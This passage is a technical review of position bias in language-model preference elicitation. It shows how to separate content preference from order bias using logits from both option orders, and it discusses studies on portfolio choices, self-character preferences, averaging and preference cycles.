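A preference question has no accuracy score, so researchers have to estimate $d$ and $b$ from the model's answers in both orders. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* does this for investments. The researchers gave 12 models pairs of portfolios, described by expected return and standard deviation, and then swapped the portfolios between A and B. Let $g$ be the logit of A minus the logit of B in the original order, and $g'$ the same difference after the swap. In the two-term model, $g = d + b$ and $g' = -d + b$, so

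$$d = \frac{g - g'}{2}, \qquad b = \frac{g + g'}{2}$$

In the example with $d = 0.5$ and $b = 1$, the two differences are 1.5 and 0.5, and these formulas recover both terms exactly.

In the seven open models, the average $b$ ranged from −0.57 in Gemma 4 31B, which favoured B, to 1.38 in Qwen3-14B, which favoured A. In some models, the average varied widely. Qwen3-8B had an average $b$ of 0.30 on one selection of portfolio pairs and about −0.99 on ten random selections.

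How often the bias decided the choice depended on how different the portfolios were. The researchers counted the pairs for which a model chose the same place in both orders:

| Type of pair | Average size of $d$ | Same place chosen in both orders |
|---|---|---|
| One portfolio has a better balance of return and risk on both measures | 6.1 | 0% |
| One has a higher return but also a higher risk | 4.2 | 14.0% |
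| Equal value, by the model's own estimated preferences | 1.8 | 42.0% |

The bias matters more in the lower rows mainly because the content preference opposing it is weaker. In the last row, the share ranged from 26.7% in Gemma 2 9B to 58.9% in Llama-3.1-70B. For one in seven of the pairs in the middle row, the order decided whether the model took the safer portfolio or the riskier one. This contradicts the main text's claim that the bias has no economic consequence because it appears only when the two portfolios are identical.

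Written reasoning increased the size of the bias in all four models tested with it, but reasoning also tends to make models more decisive, so the increase might only reflect larger logits in general. The study's scale parameter $\kappa$ measures how many logits a model gives to one unit of value, and dividing $b$ by $\kappa$ removes this effect:

| Model | $b$ without reasoning | $b$ with reasoning | Growth in the size of $b/\kappa$ |
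|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.17 | 2.63 | 3.2 times |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.72 | 2.13 | 2.9 times |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.30 | −1.14 | 1.9 times |
| Ministral 3 8B | 0.38 | 1.52 | 1.6 times |

The bias therefore grew relative to the content in all four models. A few pairs with a very large $b$ could have raised the average considerably, so reasoning need not add a steady pull towards one position. Once a model has written an argument for one portfolio, it may give almost all its probability to that portfolio's label. If it then argues for different portfolios in the two orders, that pair can produce a very large $b$. Counting how often the choice changed between orders when the models reasoned would distinguish these possibilities, but the study gives that count only for answers without reasoning.

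*The Assistant's Ideal Self* (Yazan, 2026) found that option order also matters for questions about a model's own character. Yazan asked four models which of two qualities, such as honesty or pride, a future update should improve. He tested all 496 pairs of 32 qualities in both orders, using eight versions of the question, with reasoning turned off.

| Model | Position bias (0 to 1) | Choices that changed when the options swapped places |
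|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-Terra | 0.07 | 18.8% |
| Gemma4-31B | 0.11 | 19.8% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0.36 | 43.8% |
| Claude-Sonnet-5 | 0.45 | 46.2% |

These two measures resemble skew and flip rate. If the position bias score is the net share of pairs that go to one position, nearly all of Claude-Sonnet-5's changed choices favoured the same position. GPT-5.6-Terra's went in both directions, with about 13% of pairs going to one position and 6% to the other. These changes partly cancel out, so its average bias is close to zero even though almost a fifth of its choices changed.

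### What averaging does to a preference

Yazan treats a pair as a tie if the two orders give different winners, and awards each quality half a win. This stops a preference for the first place from favouring any quality, but it also moves scores towards 50%, as he points out. Averaging probabilities has a similar effect. In the two-term model with $d = 0.5$, a stronger bias brings the average closer to indifference although the content preference never changes:

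| $b$ | X chosen when first | X chosen when second | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 62% | 62% | 62% |
| 1 | 82% | 38% | 60% |
| 2 | 92% | 18% | 55% |
| 3 | 97% | 8% | 52% |

The average moves because the same change in log-odds changes a probability less near 0% and 100%. The bias therefore raises X's probability when X is first by less than it lowers it when X is second. Averaging the log-odds avoids this. With $b = 1$, the log-odds are 1.5 and −0.5, which average to 0.5 and give the correct 62%. Calculating them requires the model's logits or enough repeated answers to estimate the probabilities. The most probable answer in each order gives only a win, a loss or a tie.

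Qwen3.8-27B chose honesty in 50.0% of the comparisons that included it when improving one quality did not harm another, and in 77.4% when it did. Yazan concludes that the model ranks honesty low when improving it harms nothing else, but won't sacrifice it to improve another quality. However, the model's choices changed with the order of the options on 43.8% of pairs overall, so many of honesty's comparisons may have been ties, with each option chosen once. The rise could then come from a weaker position bias in the second version of the question. Counting honesty's ties in each version would show how much of the rise they explain.

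It also affects tests of interventions. If removing some heads lowered $b$ from 3 to 0 and left $d$ unchanged, X's average would rise from 52% to 62%. A researcher looking only at the averages might conclude that the intervention had strengthened the model's preference for X.

*Utility Engineering* (2025) interprets ties differently, suggesting that models use order to express indifference when a question forces them to choose, for example by answering A in both orders. Averaging the two orders counts such answers as an even split, and preferences estimated this way predicted new choices much better. The interpretation fits the portfolio results, where order mattered most between options of equal value. But averaging would also improve predictions if the order effect didn't express indifference and simply hid the preferences. Answering A in both orders shows only that $b$ is larger than $d$.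 If $b$ is small, the model must be close to indifferent, but if $b = 3$, it could have a fairly strong preference that never affects its answer. These cases can be distinguished from the logits but not from the choices alone.

Even after the bias is removed, a model's preferences may also fail to form a consistent ranking. In *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) compared 50 items in each of four tasks, using random labels, four wordings and both orders of the options. In moral dilemmas about a runaway car, GPT-OSS 20B chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, the executive rather than an old woman, and the old woman rather than the athlete. In nearly all combinations of model and task, such inconsistencies were larger than random noise around a single ranking could explain.

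They also found violations within a fixed wording and order, but this is weaker evidence against position bias, which can create a cycle by itself when each pair appears in only one order. Suppose three items have content values of 0, 0.8 and 1.6, always appear in that order, and $b$ is 1. The first item beats the second, the second beats the third, and the third beats the first. The results averaged over both orders are more convincing, because a constant $b$ cannot create such a cycle there. Cycles that remain after an intervention therefore don't prove that it failed, because the model's content preferences may themselves be contradictory.

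### Changing the model and asking again

No published study appears to have removed attention heads blamed for position bias and then measured the model's preferences again in both orders. Dimino and colleagues removed heads one at a time, but measured only the gap between two companies' logits. Alam removed groups of heads and repeated forced choices with no right answer, such as whether men or women are more trustworthy. Removing these groups never lowered the rate at which the models picked one side instead of declining. That rate is a measure of social bias and doesn't show whether the pick depends on the order. *Your AI, On a Dial* (2026) is about controlling an investment bias through a single neuron, which would change $d$, not $b$.

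The closest result comes from *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, which trained Llama-3.1-8B to adopt a chosen attitude to risk. The training penalised unequal scores for identical portfolios and any departure of $g + g'$ from zero. The second penalty targets the bias directly because the sum equals $2b$. For a nearly risk-neutral target, the model chose the first option 49.9% of the time, with an average $b$ of −0.004, compared with 57.3% for an earlier version trained without these penalties. Other parts of the training also changed, so the penalties may not explain the whole difference.

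This training removed the average bias on unseen portfolios, but it also replaced the model's original preferences, as the researchers intended. To remove only the bias, they could penalise $g + g'$ together with any change in $g - g'$, which equals $2d$. The model would then have to keep its original preference on every training pair while losing its preference for a position.

The same two quantities could directly test the effect of removing heads. A researcher could calculate $d$ and $b$ for each pair of companies before and after the removal, and plot the new values of $d$ against the old ones. If the removal eliminates the bias and preserves the content preference, the points will lie close to a line with a slope of one, and $b$ will be close to zero for every pair, not just on average. A slope of one half would mean the model had lost half of its content preference. Removing random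 heads from the same layers would show how much of that loss comes from removing any heads, rather than these particular ones.
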